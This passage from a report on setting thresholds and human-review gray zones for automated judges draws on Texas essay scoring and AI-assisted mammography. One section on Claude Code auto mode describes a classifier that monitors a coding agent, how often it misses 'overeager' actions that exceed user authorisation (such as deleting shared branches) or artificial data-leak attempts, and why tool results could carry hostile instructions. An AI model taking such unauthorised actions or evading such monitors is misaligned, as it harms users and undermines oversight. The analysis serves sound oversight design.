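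The bound also applies to the average over all accepted verdicts, so it can hold even when the judge does badly on one group. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports JEV's results on three tasks with a threshold of 0.95.

| Task | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an answer is correct | 28.0% | 99.2% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 38.2% | 86.7% |
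| Rating a single response | 1.7% | 69.3% |

If a company pooled equal numbers of the three tasks, the accepted verdicts would be 91% accurate. The system would meet a 90% target even though two of the tasks fall short of it and nearly a third of the accepted ratings are wrong. Each group that matters therefore needs its own threshold, bound and labels.

Finally, the sample has to resemble the cases the judge will see, though small differences may not matter much. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches three months later, and the error stayed within the limit even though many results had changed.

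A change in difficulty is more dangerous. When Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's threshold on RewardBench, where the judges did well, and used it on two harder benchmarks, the error was 15 to 20%, above the permitted 10%. When they set it on the harder benchmarks and used it on RewardBench, the error was only 4 to 7%, which is safe but sends too many cases to reviewers. A company should therefore draw its sample from its own recent traffic, and draw a new one whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the rule. It also needs checks after launch, since traffic can change on its own.

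### Separate bounds for misses and false alarms

A single bound on residual error is a poor safeguard when violations are rare, because residual error can be very low while many violations pass. The company in the running example therefore needs separate bounds on misses and false alarms.

Jung and colleagues set several thresholds at once in their cascade by dividing *δ* equally among the judges, which keeps the chance that any threshold is bad to at most *δ*. The same division works for the two boundaries of a gray zone. If the company wants at most 15% of violations to pass and at most 30% of blocked transcripts to be harmless, with 90% confidence that both hold, each bound gets a *δ* of 5%.

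For the lower boundary, the company takes a random sample of violations. It starts with a boundary so low that nothing passes, then raises it one step at a time, each time computing the bound on the share of violations that pass. For the upper boundary, it starts so high that nothing is blocked, then lowers the boundary one step at a time, each time computing the bound on the share of blocked transcripts that are harmless. The results below assume that the samples match the true proportions exactly.

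| Step | Sample | Errors | Upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass transcripts scored 0.002 | 200 violations | 17 pass | 12.5% | 15% |
| Also pass those scored 0.02 | 200 violations | 35 pass | 22.5% | 15% |
| Block transcripts scored 0.80 | 100 blocked transcripts | 20 harmless | 27.7% | 30% |

If the system also blocked the transcripts at 0.50, 40% of all blocked transcripts would be harmless, so the upper boundary has to stay above 0.50. The system passes the lowest group, blocks the highest and sends the other 1,450 transcripts a day to reviewers. The bound on misses covers only violations that the system passes without review. Any violations that reviewers clear by mistake are additional.

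Finding violations takes most of the labelling effort. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 200 violations means labelling about 10,000 random transcripts, a full day's traffic. Collecting violations that the judge has already flagged would take less work, but that sample would leave out the ones that pass. A random sample of 500 transcripts contains only about ten violations. Even if none of the ten scored low enough to pass, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 26%.

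This is harder when errors are rare and serious. Suppose the company wants to show that no more than 5% of violations by agents that can delete customer data pass without human review. It needs a sample of at least 59 such violations, none of which passed. If they occur about once a week, collecting them takes more than a year. The company could reach 59 sooner by staging violations, but the bound would then apply only to violations like the staged ones. Until it has enough real cases, it has no statistical basis for letting any of these agents' transcripts pass without review.

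## Fitting the gray zone to the reviewers available

Error prices and a labelled sample don't reflect how many reviewers an organisation has. In the running example, where reviewers miss 20% of violations and wrongly block 5% of harmless transcripts, the cheapest boundaries send 1,200 transcripts a day to people. Suppose the staff can handle only 400 a day.

### Ranking cases by what a review saves

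The company should give its reviewers the cases where a review saves the most compared with the cheaper automatic action. Each review saves 27.75 at a score of 0.10, 0.55 at 0.02 and nothing at 0.30. With 400 reviews a day, the company should therefore review all 300 transcripts at 0.10 and 100 of those at 0.02.

| Reviews a day | Transcripts reviewed | Saved a day | Value of one more review |
|---|---|---|---|
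| 200 | 200 of the 300 at 0.10 | 5,550 | 27.75 |
| 400 | All 300 at 0.10, 100 at 0.02 | 8,380 | 0.55 |
| 1,200 | All at 0.10 and 0.02 | 8,820 | None |

Cutting reviews from 1,200 to 400 loses only 5% of the savings. But if the company picked the 400 transcripts with scores closest to 0.5, reviewers would get every transcript scored 0.30, 0.50 or 0.80 and only 100 of those scored 0.10. That would cost about 4,400 a day more than having no reviewers, because of the violations these reviewers miss.

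If some cases take longer than others, the company should rank them by the saving per minute of a reviewer's time.

The last column of the table is the figure to use when deciding whether to hire. After wages of 5 per review, a new reviewer who handles 100 cases a day is worth 2,775 a day to a company that can do 200 reviews a day, but only 55 to one that can already do 400. If the staff are on salary and have time to spare, their wages are already spent, and even the transcripts at 0.30 become slightly worth reviewing.

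### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

A fixed threshold sends a fixed share of cases to reviewers, so the number rises with volume. Suppose the company's threshold produces exactly the 400 cases a day that its reviewers can handle, and traffic rises by a quarter for ten days. Reviewers then receive 500 cases a day and end the period with a backlog of 1,000, or two and a half days of work. When traffic returns to normal, new cases again take up all the reviewers' time, so the backlog stays. A threshold should therefore leave some spare capacity.

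Waiting raises the expected cost of a review because some automatic action applies in the meantime. Suppose that waiting transcripts count as passed and that the harm from a violation builds up evenly over five days. For a transcript at 0.10, each day in the queue then adds 8 to the expected cost of review. If the wait is longer than about three and a half days, the company would have done better to block the transcript at the start. For a transcript at 0.02, review stops being worthwhile after about eight hours, so these transcripts shouldn't join a long queue.

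Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, turn this reasoning into a rule for social media platforms. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds on a post's expected harm. Lykouris and Weng object that the numbers of posts and reviewers change over time, and that expected harm doesn't fully determine how useful a review would be. A type of post that is harmless on average but occasionally very harmful may deserve a review more than a borderline type that varies little.

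Their rule, called BACID, works as follows:

1. Estimate the loss per hour, or other period, from leaving the post up and from taking it down, and take the smaller one.
2. Multiply it by the time for which people are likely to see the post. This is the loss that a review could prevent.
3. Send the post to review only if that loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting.
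4. When a reviewer is free, choose from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

The longer the review queue, the larger a post's preventable loss must be for the post to join it. The gray zone is therefore narrower when reviewers are busier.

Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its regret, which is its average loss beyond that of a benchmark with the same limits on staff. If posts stay in circulation four times as long, the worst-case regret of using only AI or only people grows about fourfold, while the upper bound on BACID's regret only doubles. BACID also did substantially better in simulations than rules that ignore the queue. However, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always judge posts correctly. A company with fallible reviewers would have to subtract the loss it expects their mistakes to cause from the preventable loss.

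Cases that don't join the queue get the automatic action with the lower expected loss. In the running example, transcripts that score below 0.091 pass and those above it are blocked. If the company could do only 200 reviews, it should block the other 100 transcripts at 0.10, though passing them would raise the expected loss only slightly. The company should also set a maximum wait, after which the automatic action becomes final. Otherwise reviewers will spend time on old cases where most of the harm has already happened.

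### Limits for individual reviewers

A company could also shrink the gray zone by setting the price of a review above its real cost. At a price of 6 instead of 5, all the transcripts at 0.02 would leave the gray zone. But the right price changes whenever a reviewer is ill or on holiday. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) therefore limit how many cases the system can assign to each reviewer.

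DeCCaF was designed for fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another predicts how likely each analyst is to be right about a particular alert. An optimiser then divides the alerts between the analysts and the automatic system to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The method can be trained on past alerts that were each reviewed by only one analyst, which matters because companies rarely pay a whole team to judge the same case.

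In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods, but it's unclear how much a real team would gain. Alves and colleagues also advise against training a judge to specialise in the cases it will keep. Such a judge would be weakest on the cases meant for reviewers, and it would have to decide those itself when too few reviewers were available.

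### A second automated stage

Putting a slower, more careful automated check in front of the reviewers can also reduce their workload. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user to approve commands and file changes, and users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes these decisions instead.

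Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. For riskier actions, a fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model examines the same input again and reasons before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of commands, which could contain hostile instructions.

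| Test | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 in real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting branches of code on a shared server when asked to "clean up old branches". With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%.

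These figures imply that the second stage wrongly blocks about 5% of the harmless actions it receives and lets through about 11% of the overeager ones. If the company in the running example put a check with those error rates between its judge and its reviewers, the system could automatically pass or block all but about 60 of the 1,200 transcripts in the gray zone. 400 reviews a day would then be more than enough. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the check does equally well on gray-zone transcripts and that reviewers don't repeat the check's mistakes.

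If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false block, the second stage is worth having only if fewer than about one in 1,300 actions is dangerous. Above that rate, the harm from the extra misses outweighs the benefit of avoiding false blocks. A single false block does little harm in auto mode, because the agent gets the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way, but frequent blocks would make the mode unusable for long tasks.

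Auto mode asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it ends the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. With the first filter alone, the agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions. This trigger counts only blocked actions, so dangerous actions that the classifier misses never bring in a person.

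In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user could immediately say whether they had agreed, but an outside reviewer with the same transcript might be just as unsure as the classifier. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

### Automated essay scoring in Texas

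Texas uses a fixed share of human review on a very large scale. When the state redesigned its STAAR school tests in 2023, the number of written answers rose six- to sevenfold (The Texas Tribune, 2024). Since December 2023, a scoring engine has given every answer in English its first score. The engine is a statistical model trained on answers that people have scored, not a chatbot. According to a state official cited in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), having people score everything would take four to five times as many scorers and cost $15 million to $20 million more a year.

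Texas aims to send about a quarter of the answers on its reading and writing tests to people, whose score is then final. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the rule and its results for 9.7 million answers.

| Reason for human scoring | Rule | Share of answers (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | About 10% of answers | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer | Signs such as unfamiliar vocabulary | 2.3% |
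| Low confidence | Lowest 10% by the engine's confidence | 16.4% |
| All reasons | About 25% | 28.2% |

The low-confidence group exceeded 10% because the agency retrained the engine on that season's answers and applied the cut-off to both versions. A percentile cut-off makes staffing easier to plan, but it sends people roughly the same share of answers no matter how many the engine has scored badly. In its report, the agency treats the 25% as a goal in itself and suggests raising the confidence cut-off or enlarging the random sample if a planned change would bring the share below that.

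The engine's confidence helped find its errors. On short answers in the random sample, the engine gave the same score as a person 87.1% of the time, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other (84.8%). On low-confidence short answers, its agreement with people fell to 72.5%, while agreement between people fell only to 78.9%. These answers were harder to score for both the engine and people, but human scoring was clearly more valuable there.

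Other reviews were largely wasted. Expert scorers read about 65,000 answers that the final version of the engine had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary and gave 97 to 100% of them a zero, in close agreement with the engine. The agency is considering whether to stop sending such answers to people. Slow scoring also reduced the data available for retraining the engine. The agency could use only 29% of the random sample of short answers and 17% of the essays, mainly because the other human scores weren't ready.

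School districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Menchaca reports that requests about the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026. The engine had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%. People score only about a quarter of all answers, so their scores are overrepresented among the corrections, although they also get the harder answers. The corrections therefore don't show that the engine is less accurate than people.

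The number of raised scores is also hard to interpret because a score can't go down on review. When scorers often disagree, rescoring will raise some scores even if the originals were at least as accurate as the new ones. A Texas court made a similar point in July 2025 when it ruled against districts that had challenged automated scoring. It said rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agree, but not which of them is right.

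Ordinary disagreement can't easily explain all the score changes, though. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts across the state submitted that year. In Dallas, scores rose on 85% of roughly 450 tests, and nearly 40% of the cases involved a rise of at least four points on a ten-point scale. Districts choose which tests to submit, but such large changes suggest a specific problem with third-grade scoring.

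Rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written reading answers in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This isn't an error rate, because nobody rescored most of the other answers. Requests also depend on who can afford them. In 2025, a review cost $50 if the score didn't change, and a Dallas principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the money.

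Since December 2025, the state has also automatically sent essays to people for rescoring when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This is much closer to ranking cases by the value of a review, because one extra point can decide whether these students pass. But the policy doesn't check students just above a level, so any who got there through an overgenerous score keep their result. The change also delayed some of the December reports.

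New tests will replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, and the law will then require this automatic rescoring. The state will have to report results within two business days after testing ends. To make that possible, students will write their essays in the first half of April and take the rest of the test in May, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). This gives scorers several weeks to score the essays before the deadline.

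## How mammography screening handles doubtful and disputed cases

Breast screening programmes check their human reviewers on every case, whereas in Texas a human scorer's decision normally stands unless a school district asks for another look. In more than 27 European countries, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram, or breast X-ray, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have recently tested AI as a replacement for one reader, as an extra reader, and as a way to decide how many people should read each mammogram.

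A reader who suspects cancer flags the mammogram. If the programme accepts the flag, it recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm, but it is less final than blocking an item because the further tests usually clear her.

### Three ways to combine two opinions

A programme can recall a woman if either reader flags her mammogram, or only if both do. It can also send flagged cases to a further reading, called arbitration or a consensus meeting, to decide whether to recall the woman.

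Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women in the German screening programme. Two radiologists from a team of ten read each mammogram. If either flagged it, both discussed it with a programme director. The results show how the rules compare when the AI system being tested is left out.

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found |
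|---|---|---|
| Both readers must flag | about 370 | about 70 |
| One average reader decides | 887 | 88 |
| Either reader can flag | 1,403 | 105 |
| Either can flag, then a meeting decides | 689 | 105 |

The first row is an estimate. Two average readers would make 1,774 flags in total, and the pair flagged 1,403 different women, so both readers must have flagged about 370 of them. Requiring agreement would have avoided most of the false recalls but lost about a third of the cancers that the pair found. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger German dataset. In it, the average reader found 87% of the cancers that the pair found, which implies that requiring agreement would have lost about a quarter of them.

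The meeting appears to have halved recalls without missing any cancers, but the table leaves out any cancers the meeting wrongly dismissed, because the study counted as healthy every woman the meeting cleared.

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed up 106,093 Dutch screening examinations for about two years, so its count of cancers includes those that screening had missed. A single radiologist found 63.9% of the cancers on average, and the eight radiologists ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Those who referred more women for tests tended to find more cancers. Length of experience made no measurable difference.

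Adding a second radiologist and a discussion raised sensitivity to 68.6% and the number of referrals from 1,315 to 1,448. Two specialists in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 extra cancers, so the gain depended heavily on who the second reader was. Referring everyone either radiologist flagged would have added only 25 more referrals and raised sensitivity to 68.8%. The two rules gave similar results partly because one radiologist could still insist on a referral after the discussion. The second reader could also see the first reader's opinion, which probably reduced disagreement.

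In the same study, pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, also read every mammogram. If every flag from one radiologist or a pair of radiographers had led to a referral, this arrangement would have found 75.2% of the cancers and referred 1.96% of women, compared with 1.36% referred by two radiologists who settled their differences. Less specialised readers can therefore be a useful check if a programme accepts more false recalls.

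### An AI system as the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether a Google AI system could replace the second reader in the UK's National Health Service. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602. Almost all the others had mammograms that the system wasn't designed to process, for example because of implants.

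The study was retrospective and did not affect anyone's care, but 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases anew for the study. In the human arm, they saw the opinions of the two original readers. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion and the boxes the AI system had drawn around suspicious areas.

Earlier studies had mostly simulated this step. Sharma and colleagues, for example, reused the original decisions on 275,900 examinations. If the AI system flagged a mammogram that both original readers had cleared, the simulation always counted it as cleared, so it couldn't show whether arbitrators would accept an AI warning about a cancer that both readers had missed.

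Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The original screening had found 352 of the 723 cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and 235 were found at the next round. Sensitivity is only about 50% because the original readers missed the other half, though many of those cancers may not have been visible yet.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
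|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity if either flag means recall | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity if either flag means recall | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

After arbitration, the AI arm's sensitivity was no worse than that of two human readers by the study's standard, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. The difference could be anywhere from 0.7 points in favour of the human readers to 3.2 points in favour of AI.

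Arbitration removed most of AI's advantage in finding cancers. The AI arm flagged about 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration but recalled only nine more after it. Arbitration prevented about 2,300 false recalls in the human arm and about 3,900 in the AI arm, but it also dismissed about 56 flagged cancers in the human arm and about 117 in the AI arm.

The number of arbitrations rose by 53% overall. It rose by 142% at the first centre, which arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the second, which arbitrates every flag. Readers at the second centre flagged more freely, perhaps because they knew that someone would check each flag. After arbitration, the two centres' results were almost the same. A company that adds an arbitration step should expect its reviewers to change how readily they flag items, and measure their error rates again.

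Warren and colleagues report that AI would cut reading time by 40%, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five readings, but their published counts give a saving of about a third under that assumption. Either way, the extra arbitrations would cancel out the saving only if each arbitration took at least as long as 25 readings.

The study also shows that arbitration is not fully repeatable. When the new panels arbitrated the same two readers' flags, they cleared 7.4% of the 352 cancers that the original screening had detected. The share was 9.8% at the centre that arbitrates every flag and 4.7% at the one that arbitrates only disagreements. Sending a case to arbitration when both readers agree that something is wrong prevents some false recalls, but it also adds a step at which a cancer can be missed.

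### Why arbitrators dismissed correct warnings

The AI arm flagged 32.4% of interval cancers before arbitration but recalled only 8.8% after it. For cancers found at the next screening round, the share fell from 34.0% to 8.1%. Warren and colleagues examined 93 women with cancer whom the AI system had flagged and the arbitrators had cleared. The original screening had found the cancer in only 13 of them.

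The AI system often warned correctly that a woman had cancer but marked the wrong place. This happened in 36 of the 84 women, out of 93, whose cancer the researchers could locate. The system marked only the cancer in 24 women, and both the cancer and other areas in 20. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, of which the system marked only one correctly. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and the extra boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing.

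Arbitrators also had information that the AI system didn't use. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A suspicious area that looks the same as it did three years ago is less worrying, and arbitrators knew that the system couldn't make that comparison. But the display showed boxes without scores, so they couldn't tell whether the system had rated an area as barely or highly suspicious.

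The arbitrators were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled the AI system, as 2,307 of those women were healthy. Accepting all the warnings they dismissed would have led to about 25 more false recalls for each additional woman with cancer who was recalled. The system had marked the cancer correctly in only 48 of the women with cancer whose warnings were dismissed, so further tests might not have found the rest.

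Distrust of AI isn't the whole explanation either, because arbitrators in the human arm cleared about 30 of the 51 cancers found later that one of the original readers had flagged. Those cases were especially hard, since the original process had already cleared them.

A more basic problem is that reviewers can confirm only what they can see. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that radiologists who re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers found no sign of cancer in 41% of them, even in hindsight. An AI system had marked the right place in 35% of the 46 and a wrong place in 24%. If an AI system detects a pattern that people can't see, a person asked to look again will usually dismiss it, and the more accurate system will appear to be raising false alarms.

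The same could happen when an automated judge detects a violation from a pattern spread across a long transcript. If reviewers' verdicts are the only test of the judge, its best detections will count as errors. A company can reduce this by showing reviewers the judge's score and the passages it is based on. It can also look for new evidence, as a screening programme does with an ultrasound, or check later how often dismissed warnings with a given score turned out to be right.

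### An AI system as a third reader

Lehnen and colleagues kept both human readers and added Transpara, an AI system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. Every examination that scored 10 went to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI results. The study was prospective, so the meeting's decisions determined which women had further tests.

The AI system found ten cancers that both readers had missed, an increase of 9.5%. It also added 861 cases to the meetings and led to 149 more recalls. At the meetings, 17% of the women flagged only by the AI system were recalled, compared with 49% of those flagged by a radiologist. About 7% of the women recalled because of AI alone had cancer.

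In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, 22% of the women recalled after a flag from AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from a single radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. Both figures depend on how strict the AI threshold and the panel are, so neither is a general measure of how far to trust an AI warning.

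Transpara was useful as a third reader because it made different mistakes from the human readers, but some of its mistakes were serious. It missed 13 cancers that people found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. The nine invasive cancers that only Transpara found were all of a lower-risk type.

Lehnen and colleagues also calculated that one radiologist with AI would have found about 110 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, though the difference could be due to chance. Two radiologists with AI found about five more cancers than one radiologist with AI, but this took another 15,356 readings and 416 discussions.

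### Letting the AI score decide who reads

All the designs so far involve two or more opinions on every examination. A programme can save more time by using the AI score to decide which examinations need people. Leibig and colleagues simulated a design in which one radiologist decided the examinations in a gray zone and the AI system decided all the others.

They set the boundaries by fixing sensitivity and specificity, much as in the medical procedure described earlier. In the main version, 97% of cancers in a separate sample scored above the lower boundary and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one. The table shows the results for 82,851 examinations from two other screening sites, weighted to match the normal frequency of cancer.

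| Design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy women passed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone with one cut-off | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Boundaries at 95% and 98% | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| Boundaries at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Boundaries at 99% and 98% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| Boundaries at 97% and 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |

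The AI system alone was worse than a radiologist, but the two together were better than either alone, because the system was very accurate on the examinations it was confident about. Its AUROC was 0.982 on those and 0.951 overall. The last four rows show that a more cautious lower boundary increases the number of cancers found but also the number of false alarms, because radiologists read more healthy women's examinations and flag some by mistake. A looser upper boundary also increases both, but leaves the number of automatic passes unchanged.

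The test conditions favoured the system. The dataset included only cancers that double reading had found, so it couldn't show how the system would handle cancers that people miss. The study compared the system with one radiologist, not two, and the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* reports a Norwegian simulation of automatic passes. Passing every examination with an AI score of 1 to 5 would have removed 55.4% of 99,489 examinations from the readers' workload but missed 15 of the 688 screen-detected cancers. Also passing scores of 6 and 7 would have removed about 15,300 more examinations and missed six more cancers, or one for every 2,550 additional examinations.

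Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands simulated screening with an AI system that gave each examination a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the simulation, which used half of 41,469 examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. For the uncertainty measure, the researchers chose the entropy of the score for the most suspicious region, which is highest when cancer and no cancer seem equally likely. If uncertainty was low, the system decided alone. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

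Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations. The programme would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations instead of 6.7, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The uncertainty measure worked as intended, since the AI system's AUROC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it wasn't. But on the certain cases, it found 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists.

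AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls, but Verboom noted that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Having radiologists check those recalls would add little work, because they would involve fewer than 1% of women.

### Results from routine screening

A simulation can't show how radiologists would react to AI advice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a later version of Vara's system in use at 12 German sites. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and in the AI group at least one of them used the AI software.

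The software tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as "normal" before anyone read them and flagged the most suspicious 1.5% for a second-look alert. The radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing the alert. The software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist cleared the mammogram.

- The system rated 3,959 examinations as suspicious enough for an alert.
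- In 2,233 of them, a radiologist had cleared the mammogram and saw the alert.
- Radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 cases.
- The programme recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer.

Of the women recalled after an alert, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues believe these cancers would have been missed without the alerts, though the other reader might have flagged some of them. They don't yet know how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

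After statistical adjustment, 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with similar recall rates. The unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the gap comes from the adjustment. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software and could see the "normal" tags in advance. Some read the normal cases with it and then switched to other software for the difficult ones, which left more cancers in the control group. The researchers got similar results when they tested their adjustment in several ways, but an observational study can't rule out other differences between the groups.

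Readers found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the system had tagged as normal. If nobody had read those examinations, the estimated increase in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. But readers who see a "normal" tag may look less carefully, so they could have missed other cancers. Eisemann and colleagues are still following up the women to count interval cancers.

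### The Swedish randomised trial

MASAI, a trial in southern Sweden, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

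*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the two-year follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

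| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This is the best evidence that a screening programme can reduce the number of human readings without missing more cancers. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial still met its main goal, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more.

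The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Earlier treatment may have helped some of the women with these cancers, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them.

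The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the choice between one and two readers, because the radiologists had AI marks to guide them. Its results apply to a specific version of the software. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of an AI model gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for an older one. Updating the software while keeping the cut-off at 10 therefore effectively changes the threshold.

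### Disagreement, low confidence or high risk

Disagreement between readers, one of three reasons these studies use for an extra review, can catch errors that a single reader makes with confidence. In Verboom's simulation, the one screen-detected cancer that AI would have missed was a case where the AI's prediction was certain and the two radiologists had disagreed. But disagreement requires at least two opinions on every case, and it can't reveal an error that both readers make.

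Flagging cases by low confidence requires only one judge, so it takes much less compute. It finds hard cases, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. In Verboom's data, 8.6 per 1,000 of the uncertain examinations showed cancer, compared with 9.8 per 1,000 of the certain ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain results. That is a good reason to have a person read their mammograms, but it doesn't mean they were more likely to have cancer.

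In MASAI, a high risk score triggers the extra reading, which therefore goes to the cases most likely to contain a cancer. This works well when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but it gives no extra protection to a woman whose cancer has a low score.

PRAIM's alert combined two of these triggers and was very efficient. It appeared only when the AI score was very high and a radiologist had disagreed.

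| Which cases people looked at | Reviews | Cancers found | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high AI score, cleared by a radiologist (PRAIM) | 2,233 | 204 | 11 |
| AI score of 10, cleared by two radiologists (Lehnen and colleagues) | 861 | 10 | 86 |
| Tagged "normal" by AI (PRAIM) | 154,891 | 20 | 7,745 |

The comparison is rough because a case that two radiologists have cleared is less likely to contain a visible cancer than one that a single radiologist has cleared, and a discussion between three people takes longer than a second look. Still, the comparison shows differences so large that the choice of trigger clearly matters.

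The rule for acting on a flag also affects how many women are recalled. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that using AI to sort examinations kept detection steady and cut recalls by 11%. When AI replaced one reader, detection was also steady, but the effect on recalls ranged from a small fall to a 90% rise. The studies with unusually large effects recalled every woman whom either reader had flagged.

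### Using these methods with an automated judge

A company could easily copy PRAIM's alert. Reviewers would read each transcript without seeing the judge's score, and would be prompted to look again only if they cleared a transcript that the judge had scored very high. This keeps the first opinion independent and limits the number of prompts.

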